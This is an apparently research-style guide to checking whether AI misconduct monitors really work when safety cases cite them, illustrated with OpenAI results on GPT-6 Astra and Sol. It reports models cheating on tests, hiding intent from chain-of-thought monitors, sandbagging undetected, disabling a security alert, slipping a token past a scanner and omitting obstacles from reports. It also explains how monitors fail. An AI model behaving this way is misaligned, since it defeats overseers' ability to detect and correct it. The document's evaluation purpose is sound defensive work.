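A third monitor may not help either if two of the three share their errors. The calculation can overestimate the accuracy of those two and underestimate that of the independent one. A developer who kept the two monitors with the highest estimates would then discard the only one that could have corrected the others.

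Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician always makes the correct diagnosis, though tempting, biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. The same would happen if a team treated its most experienced engineer's verdicts as ground truth.

### Separating builder, monitor and monitored system

Two checks can fail together because both depend on work done by the monitored model. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reportedly helped debug its own evaluation infrastructure. Any fault that a model introduces into such infrastructure, or fails to fix, can affect every test that runs on it, even if the model meant no harm. If a change silently drops the end of long transcripts, ten different tests may all miss misconduct that occurs late in a task. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened monitoring during routine software work.

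If a developer still wants a model's help with this work, people can review the model's changes, and another team can repeat some of the tests on infrastructure the model has never touched. The planted cases should stay where the model can't read them, since it might otherwise adapt the code or its own behaviour to them.

Grading needs the same care. Yeadon and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to help label the physics solutions, so they excluded both models from the panel of monitors. They also disclosed that they had accidentally consulted Fable 5, one of the monitors, on roughly three disputed solutions. Leaving Fable 5 out of the calculation changed the main effect of the false reference answers only from 66 to 64 points. Some overlap remained, because GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions it helped to label and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a third of those it judged as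 a monitor. Physicists independently labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, which limits the influence of any one model.

For each pair of monitors or reviewers that a safety case presents as separate evidence, a reviewer can check what they share:

1. Inputs. Do both read the same transcript, log or test result? If so, testers should alter or remove that item and see whether both verdicts change. At least one check should use a record that the other doesn't read.
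2. Training data. Did both learn from the same labelled examples, or did one learn from the other's verdicts? Testers should compare their misses on cases from a source that neither has seen.
3. Base model. Do both come from the same model or the same company, or from the same family as the monitored system? Even if they don't, the safety case should report how many planted cases both missed, alongside the number each missed separately.
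4. Builders. Did the same people define misconduct, write the instructions or choose the thresholds for both? A second team should receive the purpose of the monitor but write its own list of what to look for.
5. Write access. Can the monitored system, or an agent built on the same model, change either monitor's code, settings or stored records? If it can, someone should remove that access, and a person should compare the current versions with copies that the system could never alter.

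## Revalidating the monitor when the system changes

A monitor's sensitivity depends on the system it monitors. The coding agent's monitor flagged 45 of 50 deletions that testers had planted in transcripts from the version of the agent then in use. A later version may write shorter reasoning or use different tools, and the unchanged monitor may then flag only 30 of 50. The old result still holds for the old version, but a safety case for the new version can't use it without evidence that the monitor detects misconduct equally well in both.

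The danger is greatest when a developer trains the system on the monitor's readings, picks a version because it raised few flags, or moves to a new model that writes out less of its reasoning. Each of these can lower the number of flags while misconduct continues, and the drop will look like an improvement in the system's behavior.

### What a falling flag rate can mean

The share of tasks that a monitor flags is

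flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate.

The first term counts misconduct the monitor flags, and the second counts harmless tasks it flags by mistake. Suppose for now that there are no false alarms. With a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 80%, the flag rate is 0.8%. With a new version, the flag rate falls to 0.4%. The table shows three of the many ways this could happen.

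| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Flag rate | Missed per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 200 |
| New version, misconduct halved | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | 100 |
| New version, sensitivity halved | 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 600 |
| New version, misconduct doubled | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 1,600 |

The same fall in flags can mean that half as much misconduct gets past the monitor, or eight times as much.

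A change in false alarms can also change the number of flags. In the running example, 800 of the monitor's 1,000 flags were false. If the agent's misconduct halved and nothing else changed, the flags would fall only to about 900. If instead the new version's phrasing halved the false alarms, the flags would fall to 600 with no change in misconduct. A developer who compares versions should therefore count only confirmed flags. This excludes false alarms, but a change in the count could still come from either prevalence or sensitivity.

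### Training on the monitor's readings

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested what happens when a monitor's verdict becomes part of the training signal. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks in which it could sometimes earn its reward by cheating on the tests instead of writing working code. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the chain of thought and detected the cheating well, because the reasoning model tended to write down its plans. The researchers then added a penalty to the reward whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in the reasoning.

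A little of this pressure made the agent more capable and better behaved. Under too much pressure, the agent left its intention out of the chain of thought and kept cheating at a significant rate. The monitor raised fewer flags while the misconduct continued, which means that training had lowered the sensitivity term in the equation.

A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose an agent solves 20% of a set of hard tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.2. Cheating always earns 1, minus a penalty of 1 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags 80% of the agent's cheating, cheating also earns 0.2 on average, so it has no advantage. If the monitor flags only 10%, cheating earns 0.9 on average. The reward therefore favours any change that makes cheating harder to detect, whether or not the agent has anything like a plan to deceive.

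Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept what they call a monitorability tax by not applying strong pressure directly to the chain of thought. Developers who do this give up an easy way to improve the model's behaviour so that the chain of thought remains a readable record of what is wrong with that behaviour. OpenAI's rule that automated graders should not see the chain of thought follows this advice, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company is "fairly confident" that Astra's training included no significant direct grading of the chain of thought.

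Training can still put indirect pressure on the reasoning. The graders still read the model's actions and its messages to the user, and OpenAI confirms that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. The same network writes the reasoning and the final message, so a tendency to describe its work favourably could spread from the message to the reasoning. Any reward for short answers or low computing costs may also leave less text for a monitor to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also raises the concern that a model may become less monitorable if its training or prompt reveals that its reasoning is being read.

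The developer's engineers can also train against the monitor by hand, if they adjust a training environment after each flag and stop when the flags stop. This puts much weaker pressure on the model than a penalty on every task, and ignoring a serious flag would be irresponsible. But the safety case should mention these adjustments, because after many rounds of them, an absence of flags is partly a result of the engineers working towards it.

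### Choosing the version with the fewest flags

Choosing between versions of a system can do the same damage, even if none of them was trained on the monitor's readings. Suppose a developer has trained three versions of the coding agent and will release the one with the lowest rate of confirmed flags.

| Version | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Confirmed flag rate | Missed per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
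| A | 1.0% | 80% | 0.80% | 200 |
| B | 0.6% | 80% | 0.48% | 120 |
| C | 1.2% | 35% | 0.42% | 780 |

The developer sees only the fourth column and chooses C, which commits the most misconduct. With B, less than a sixth as much would have got through. The harm depends on how much the versions differ in how visible their misconduct is to the monitor. If the monitor were equally sensitive to all three, the flag rates would rank them correctly.

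Chance adds a smaller error. If five equally good versions each have an expected 100 flags, the lowest of their five counts will average about 88. The developer can correct this by running the chosen version on fresh tasks, where its count will tend to be close to 100. Fresh tasks won't correct the error for version C, because its misconduct will be just as hard to detect in the new sample.

### Keeping one monitor out of training and selection

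The developer can fix both problems by keeping at least one monitor's readings out of training and version selection. For the coding agent, this monitor could be the script that compares the repository before and after each task. If the script catches half of each version's misconduct, its measured rates will be 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.6% for A, B and C, which will show the developer that C's low flag count was misleading.

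The monitor kept out of training has to use something other than the chain of thought as input, since a second chain-of-thought monitor would also have missed the cheating that the model left unstated in Baker and colleagues' experiment. The people who design rewards should also not see the held-out monitor's individual flags, since they could start adjusting the rewards in response.

A monitor can serve as an independent check only while nobody acts on its results. If the developer switches from C to B because of the script, the script's low rate for B is no longer independent of that choice. The cleanest response is to find out why the two monitors disagree, fix the cause, and then measure the result with something that neither training nor selection has used, such as a random sample that people read alongside the file records. Serious alerts are an exception. If the script detects the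 agent wiping a database, somebody has to intervene, and the developer should then stop treating the script as an independent check for that kind of misconduct.

The same reasoning applies to behavioural tests. After Astra's training had finished, OpenAI built two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions, so those two tests could not have shaped the model. Good results on them are therefore stronger evidence than good results on tests the training team had been watching for months.

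### How researchers measure monitorability

A new model can expose less of its reasoning even if nobody used a monitor to train or select it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model rates each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The method needs no examples of misconduct, so a developer can easily run it on every new version. But it measures how a model writes by default, and Emmons and colleagues regard it as a complement to tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

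A model's default behaviour can be misleading because it may write out its reasoning either from habit or because it can't do the task otherwise. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* criticises existing tests for not separating the two. The habit could disappear in the next version, but the need to write out reasoning remains until the model becomes more capable.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) introduced a more direct approach. One model performs a task, a second model monitors it and answers a question about what the first did, and testers compare that answer with a label from a separate grader. In some tasks, testers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the result. In others, only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a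 third group, testers ask about a property they can measure in the output, such as whether the code cheats. They repeat the tests with monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything.

They summarise the results in a score called g-mean², which is

sensitivity × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.72. One that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The score is useful for comparing models but doesn't show which factor has changed. A monitor that catches 90% of misconduct with 40% false alarms scores 0.54, and so does one that catches 60% with 10% false alarms, although the second misses four times as much. On one set of coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra's slightly better score at longer reasoning lengths came from false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts, not from better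 detection of Astra's cheating. A safety case should therefore report sensitivity separately.

On average, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, Sol, when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when testers compared reasoning of similar length, but persisted in two environments. Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, partly because, in one environment where both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra hid them less well. When the monitor saw everything, as OpenAI's production monitor does, Astra scored lower across most reasoning lengths.

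Astra also depends less on written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long a person would need to solve the mathematics problems that each model solves half the time without a chain of thought. The estimate rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Schulz's two-part case requires the developer to show that a model can't do the dangerous task without written reasoning, and an argument that showed this for Sol may not hold for Astra.

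### How researchers measure controllability

Controllability is the share of cases in which a model can change its chain of thought on instruction. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests for it called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase letters or avoid certain words, and checks whether the model followed the instruction in its reasoning. Low scores are better, because a model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't control what the reasoning reveals either.

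In the study OpenAI reported in March 2026, models struggled to control their reasoning even when told that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and with additional training after the first stage. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

Six months later, that conclusion needed revising. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, contrary to the earlier pattern. OpenAI is still investigating why. It found that the rise correlates with the growing ability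 to work without written reasoning, and it doubts that architectural changes explain it. The rule against grading the chain of thought may well be necessary to keep controllability low, but it was not enough with Astra.

Putting 60.9% into the flag-rate equation would be a mistake, because the figure measures how often a model obeys an instruction about style, and nobody gives the coding agent such instructions in ordinary work. The figure also depends on the test, since AISI's own version gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's later experiments, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, and that the researchers treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk. The rise is a reason to measure the monitor's sensitivity again, but a developer can't infer the new sensitivity from it.

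Tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave come closer to that, and their results depend heavily on the type of misconduct and on what the monitor sees. When Astra attacked a decoy server, a monitor that saw the whole transcript caught every successful attack. A monitor that saw only the reasoning also caught every attack, but it caught substantially fewer when the testers told Astra about the monitor. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to detect. On a software-engineering benchmark, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor flagged less than half of it, and 2.1% when the testers told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI concedes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

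Monitorability tests have a similar weakness. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less of its cheating than when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. A model that recognised a monitorability test could in principle write more openly there than in ordinary work. A developer who relies on such a test is therefore assuming that the model writes as openly in ordinary work as it does in the test, and a reviewer should add an arrow for that assumption to the diagram.

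### Half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, with evidence that it was better behaved and harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents these as separate findings, but the flag-rate equation connects them.

To compare Sol and Astra on the same work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had each model produce a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated each result's severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's results at level 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%).

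Chance is a poor explanation. If the two models had the same underlying flag rate, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons. A 95% interval for the true reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. But the reduction is in flags. Leaving false alarms aside,

(Astra's prevalence / Sol's prevalence) × (sensitivity on Astra / sensitivity on Sol) = 34/73 ≈ 0.47.

Astra may have committed a little under half as much serious misconduct as Sol, or the monitor may have caught a little under half as large a share of it. OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and in its other tests Astra's chain of thought tended to contain less incriminating evidence, so a fall in the monitor's sensitivity is a realistic possibility. False alarms could also explain the difference. If 39 of Sol's 73 flags were mistaken and none of Astra's were, the monitor would have caught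 34 real cases from each model.

Some details of the simulation count against a general loss of sensitivity in the monitor. Flags for credential searches rose, which would be surprising if the monitor had just become worse at reading Astra. The published examples of serious flags also involve conspicuous actions, such as extracting a service's secret token and using it to read messages. A monitor that sees actions might catch these even when the reasoning is brief.

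OpenAI also checked whether Astra behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check has the same limitation as the flags, because it finds only suspicions that the model wrote down. OpenAI gives more weight to another check, in which a judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair and chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

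### The other evidence about Astra's behaviour

OpenAI has better evidence than the flags. Several tests are scored on what the model did or told the user, so Astra could not improve its score merely by writing less in its chain of thought. The table also includes one test by AISI and one by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
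| Tried to get around a reviewer's refusal of a command | 5% | 0% |
| Kept trying after a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy server during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
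| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

If a reviewer applies the removal test and sets aside the 34 and 73 flags, the first six rows still support the claim that Astra behaves better, so OpenAI's case for Astra's alignment isn't circular. But the halved flag count adds little to the evidence in those rows until somebody has measured the monitor's sensitivity on Astra.

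The rows also have weaknesses. At one setting, Apollo found signs in the reasoning that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence in either direction, because of this result and its short testing period. OpenAI points out that the absence of attacks on two decoy services is little evidence about other situations.

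The last row shows the opposite result. AISI placed the models in simulated security tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed a full simulated attack on outside software more than four times as often as Sol. Part of the difference may reflect skill, since only completed attacks were counted. In another comparison, making the task's limits more explicit reduced Astra's out-of-scope behaviour from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its behaviour. The result doesn't contradict a fall in misconduct during everyday coding, but it shows that how common misconduct is has to be measured for each kind of work.

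### What new seeded tests on Astra would settle

A seeded test could separate the two factors in the equation if it used the kinds of acts that OpenAI flagged in the simulation. Testers would have both models carry out the same 100 serious violations, confirm from the state of the workspace that each one took place, remove the instructions to commit them from the transcripts, and run the monitor on both sets. Inserting a violation into one of Astra's old transcripts would not be enough, because the question is partly what Astra writes when it commits one.

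Suppose the monitor flags 80 of Sol's 100 violations, and all 107 flags in the simulation are correct. The table shows what different results for Astra would mean.

| Flagged for Astra | Sensitivity compared with Sol | Astra's misconduct compared with Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | the same | 47% |
| 60 of 100 | three-quarters | 62% |
| 40 of 100 | half | 93% |
| 30 of 100 | three-eighths | 124% |

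If the result were near the top, OpenAI could fairly claim that serious misconduct had halved in these simulated tasks, but if it were near the bottom, the halved flags would be no evidence of improvement. A hundred cases per model would be enough to tell 80% from 40% with confidence, though not 80% from 75%.

A model may reason differently when it commits misconduct on instruction than when it does so on its own. A random audit of the simulated tasks would help with this problem. If reviewers with access to the reconstructed workspaces read about 4,800 of Astra's unflagged tasks and found no serious violations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 34 missed cases, and sensitivity would be at least about 50%. This bound is modest for so much reading, but it would rule out the bottom two rows of the table if the monitor did catch 80% of Sol's violations.

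GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, drew 42 serious flags in a similar simulation of 50,319 tasks, 36% fewer than the 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its controllability was 23.2%, not far above its predecessor's 16.1%, and telling it about a monitor did not make it evasive in the decoy test. A large loss of monitor sensitivity is therefore a less plausible explanation for GPT-6 Sol's lower count than for Astra's. The smaller number of flags makes the size of the improvement uncertain, and the monitor still needs to be tested on this model.

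A validation on GPT-6 Astra would not cover the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the newer model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some evaluations. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be too pessimistic, since monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. But a safety case that cited a steady flag rate as evidence of steady behaviour in GPT-6.2 Astra would need a new measurement of the monitor's sensitivity.

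Developers release new versions too often to repeat every test on each one. They can rerun a small seeded set on each version and watch for warning signs that are easy to measure, such as shorter chains of thought, more empty ones, or higher controllability. Any marked change should trigger the full validation. OpenAI has said that it will not accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. A developer who adopts such a limit should write it down as a minimum sensitivity for each type of misconduct before seeing the results, because it is easier to justify a low minimum once the monitor's score is known.

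## Writing and reviewing the case so that independence can be checked

A reviewer often reads about a validation months after it took place, when the engineers may no longer remember who chose the threshold or what the labellers could see. Unless the author recorded these details at the time, the reviewer cannot tell an independent validation from a circular one.

### The author's steps

1. State the monitor's validity as a separate claim with its own evidence.
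2. Record where every label came from.
3. Fix the pass and fail criteria before the test.
4. Reserve some test cases and one monitor.
5. State which changes to the system void the validation.

The claim in step 1 should name the versions, the work and the kind of misconduct. For the coding agent it might read, "Version 7 of the monitor flags at least 80% of unrequested test deletions by version 3 of the agent, in tasks of up to two hours." Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, advise splitting the use of evidence into a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful". Here the measured claim is that the monitor flagged 45 of 50 planted deletions, and the useful claim is the 80% figure for the agent's own deletions. The useful claim follows only if the planted deletions resemble the real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby would write this condition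 into the argument as a side-claim, where a reviewer can challenge it.

For step 2, the author notes who assigned each label, what that person or model could see, and which written rule they applied. A label needs two entries when a model infers it from a user's complaint, one for the user and one for the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unfamiliar failures from the way users respond. A user who complains has normally not seen the monitor's flags, so the complaint is independent of them, but the model that interprets it may share the monitor's errors. The agent's own account of its work is a poor source of labels. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to a passage that thezvi quotes.

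Step 3 responds to a known weakness in AI testing. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute complained that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, lacked hypotheses and control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute compared this work with 1970s research in which excited scientists misread anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. The article also describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers kept trying to make a model blackmail a fictional user until it did. Researchers who run such tests reply that they show what a model can do in particular circumstances. That is a fair defence of a demonstration, but a validation has to estimate a rate, and a team can't do that by adjusting the test until it likes the result.

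Suppose the developer wants a pass criterion that would show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor's sensitivity is at least 95%. Flagging all of 59 planted cases would be enough, but a monitor with a true sensitivity of 98% would do this only about 30% of the time. With 181 planted cases, the developer can allow four misses and make the same claim, and the 98% monitor would pass about 70% of the time. The developer has to choose between these designs before testing. It also has to report every attempt, because a monitor whose sensitivity is just under 95% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer runs the test ten times with fresh cases, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40%.

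Reserved test cases lose their value once engineers have seen the results and adjusted the monitor, so the safety case's author should log each use. A monitor is reserved if nobody uses its readings to train the system or choose between versions.

For step 5, the author of the coding agent's case might list a new model version, a new tool, a longer time limit, a different message format, and any change to the monitor's instructions or threshold. Changes to the monitor are easy to overlook. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it tested the new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. It then tuned the safeguards further to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company says this did not weaken them, but the replay tested the earlier, deliberately conservative version. Someone would have to repeat the replay on the tuned version to support the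 company's claim.

### The reviewer's questions

The first four questions are for the test report. The others require the reviewer to ask for logs and records.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| 1. What does the case claim about the monitor, and for which versions, work and misconduct? | It makes no such claim, or says only that the monitor is "accurate". |
| 2. Who or what produced the labels and the test tools, and what could they see? | The monitor, the monitored system, or nobody knows. |
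| 3. What still supports the monitor without the readings used to certify the system? | Nothing, or only the system's good record. |
| 4. Which result would have failed the monitor, and when did the team decide this? | No result would have, or the team decided after the test. |
| 5. How many unflagged tasks did somebody check, and how did they choose them? | None, or only tasks that drew complaints. |
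| 6. Which activity did the monitor never receive? | "None", with no count from the system's own records. |
| 7. What do two supposedly separate checks share? | They read the same material, and nobody has counted the cases that both miss. |
| 8. What has changed since the validation? | Something on the author's list, with no new test. |

If an answer falls in the right-hand column, reviewers cannot approve the claim about the monitor, but the developer may still be able to justify the system without that claim, by relying on something else. OpenAI writes that during research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems), because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. A developer that relies on containment needs separate evidence that it works. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the sandbox.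 Network records kept outside the sandbox could show whether they succeeded, so the result need not depend on a misconduct monitor.

If the developer uses the monitor only as a safeguard and validates it with seeded tests, Question 5 applies only when the case also includes any claim about how often the system misbehaves.

### How Assurance 2.0 assesses confidence

Assurance 2.0 gives the author and the reviewer a common way to record doubts. It aims for what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which means the evidence is strong enough, and the answers to objections thorough enough, that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Other doubts may remain if people have identified them and are confident that they would not change the decision.

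The assessment starts with a logical check that the claims below a parent claim are together enough to prove it. If they only make it likely, Bloomfield and Rushby infer that the step is fallacious or a claim is missing. For example, "the monitor raised no flag" does not prove "the task was harmless", so the author has to add and support a claim about the monitor's sensitivity. That support may still be poor, since the author could cite the circular accuracy test.

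Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore also weigh the evidence. They use confirmation measures, which are formulas for how strongly evidence supports a claim, and require the weight to cross a threshold. A standard measure, associated with the statistician I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

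weight = log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)].

A ratio of 1 gives a weight of zero, which means the evidence favors neither the claim nor its denial. The table applies the ratio to results from the earlier examples. The last two rows use the trial in which the monitor stayed silent, first with a probability of 0.50 that the monitor works and then with 0.95.

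| Evidence | Claim | Denial | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accuracy, every task labelled harmless | Sensitivity is 90% | Sensitivity is 10% | about 1 |
| 45 of 50 planted deletions flagged | Sensitivity is 90% | Sensitivity is 60% | about 80,000 |
| 45 of 50 planted deletions flagged | Sensitivity is 90% | Sensitivity is 80% | about 6 |
| Silence, monitor at 0.50 | System is safe | System is unsafe | 1.8 |
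| Silence, monitor at 0.95 | System is safe | System is unsafe | 6.9 |

The 99% from the circular test carries almost no weight. The seeded test rules out a sensitivity of 60% but is only moderate evidence against 80%, so an author can make a result look stronger by comparing the claim with an alternative that is easy to rule out. A reviewer should ask for a comparison with the most plausible way the claim could be false.

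The measure also guards against crediting a test report for a high final probability when the report contributed nothing. If a reviewer is 97% sure that the monitor works before reading the report, and the report has a weight of zero, she will still be 97% sure afterwards.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine probabilities from the bottom of an argument to the top only for cases that have passed the logical check, so a high probability can't make up for a bad argument. They also expect developers to look vigorously for defeaters while writing the case, to guard against confirmation bias, and to record how they resolved each one so that reviewers needn't repeat the work.

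Some defeaters have no complete answer. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system built to tolerate two faults. The designers have good reason to expect no more than two on any mission, but a third could still occur. They can estimate how likely this is and how much harm would follow, multiply the two to get the risk, and decide whether to accept it. Somebody should make this decision consciously and record it in the case. The evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", in which they explain how they understand the system, what they think of the case, and whether they would deploy the system.

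### "The monitor is silent because it cannot see"

Every case that cites an absence of flags should include this defeater, which challenges the inference from "no flag" to "no misconduct". The defeater can be true for several reasons, and each requires different evidence.

| Why the monitor may be silent | Evidence that would answer the doubt |
|---|---|
| It never received the activity. | Job records from a machine the agent can't write to, matched with the monitor's own list of what it read |
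| It raised a flag that reached nobody. | Harmless test violations, planted in live work at random times, each followed by an alert to a person |
| The material it read contained no sign of the misconduct. | A random audit of unflagged tasks by people who use file and network records |
| The signs were there, but it didn't recognise them. | Seeded tests, including some in which the agent's reasoning gives nothing away |

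More months without a flag would not resolve any of these doubts. The second can arise without bad intent. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese news summary, describes an agent at OpenAI whose user had told it not to send messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications and disabled a security alert. Planting one violation a day would soon have exposed the fault. If 30 such tests in a row produced alerts, the rule of three would put the rate of lost alerts at 10% or less.

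In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had not seen its long-running model seriously circumvent the safeguards in the weeks since employees regained access. The replay partly resolves the fourth doubt, because the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than the old ones in situations where OpenAI knew what to look for. It does not address the third. When the model earlier split the authentication token to get past a scanner, it announced what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user. A reviewer would want to know whether the monitor also catches such an act when the model doesn't announce it.

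An author who cannot answer one of the doubts should leave it in the case as a residual doubt and narrow the claim above it. For example, without an audit based on file records, the author has to narrow "the agent rarely commits misconduct" to "the agent rarely commits misconduct that shows in its transcript".

### The coding agent's case, repaired

In the circular version, the team labelled every task harmless because of the agent's good record and then used the monitor's score on those labels to support that record. In the repaired version, engineers read all 1,000 flagged tasks and 4,950 unflagged ones chosen at random. The tasks arrive in one shuffled queue, so the engineers don't know which ones the monitor flagged. They judge each task from copies of the repository made before and after it. At ten minutes per task, the work takes about 990 hours.

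The engineers find misconduct in 200 of the flagged tasks and three of the unflagged ones. As before, finding three cases in such a sample means, with 95% confidence, that at most 155 were missed. Testers had also planted 20 violations in the queue, and the engineers recognised 16, or 80%. Dividing 200 and 155 by 0.8 to allow for violations the engineers overlook gives about 250 real cases among the flagged tasks and at most about 194 among the unflagged ones.

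| Item | Circular version | Repaired version | Now rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent seldom commits misconduct in ordinary work. | In these 100,000 tasks, this version committed recognisable misconduct at most about 444 times. | B, C |
| B | The monitor raised no flag on 99,000 tasks. | About 250 of the 1,000 flagged tasks contained misconduct. | E |
| C | A task without a flag is almost always harmless. | At most about 194 of the 99,000 unflagged tasks contained misconduct. | E, F |
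| D | The monitor's verdict matched the label on 99% of the tasks. | The monitor caught at least about 56% of the misconduct in this record. | B, C |
| E | All 100,000 tasks carry the label "harmless". | Engineers who saw no flags labelled 5,950 tasks and found 16 of 20 planted violations. | File copies, planting record |
| F | (absent) | The list of tasks is complete. | Job records from a separate machine |

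The crossing-out method removes the records first, then E and F, then B and C, then A and D. Nothing remains, so the diagram contains no circle. Claim A no longer depends on claim D, because the audit supports the statement about the agent even if the monitor is poor. A worse monitor would have left more misconduct in the unflagged tasks, and the engineers would have found more of it in their sample.

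The seeded test belongs in a separate branch, under the claim that the monitor works as a safeguard. That branch can include the claim that the monitor flags at least about 80% of planted deletions. If testers also planted 50 harmless edits with the same script and the monitor flagged only two, the editing itself would not explain the high flag rate for deletions.

The repaired numbers are much worse than 99%, and they also have weaknesses. The engineers found 16 of 20 planted violations, but they could have done so even if they recognise only 60% of misconduct, and the limit in claim A would then be about 590. The 56% in claim D assumes that the engineers overlook the same share of misconduct in flagged and unflagged tasks. If they overlook a larger share in unflagged tasks, the monitor's sensitivity is below 56%.

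The case still doesn't show that the agent means no harm, because the labels describe only its acts. It can't cover misconduct that leaves no trace in the repository, such as sending data elsewhere, until somebody audits network records too. It doesn't cover very rare disasters, because the sample would probably not include a type of act that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. It also doesn't show that anyone stopped the agent in time, because the engineers read the tasks afterwards. The next version of the agent needs a new measurement.

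### OpenAI's post on measuring alignment

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI published a post describing the evidence it uses to judge alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to use proxies because nobody can put a model in every possible situation. A developer could easily build a safety case from the post's three kinds of evidence, though the post itself is not one, and the reviewer's questions can help establish what each kind could support.

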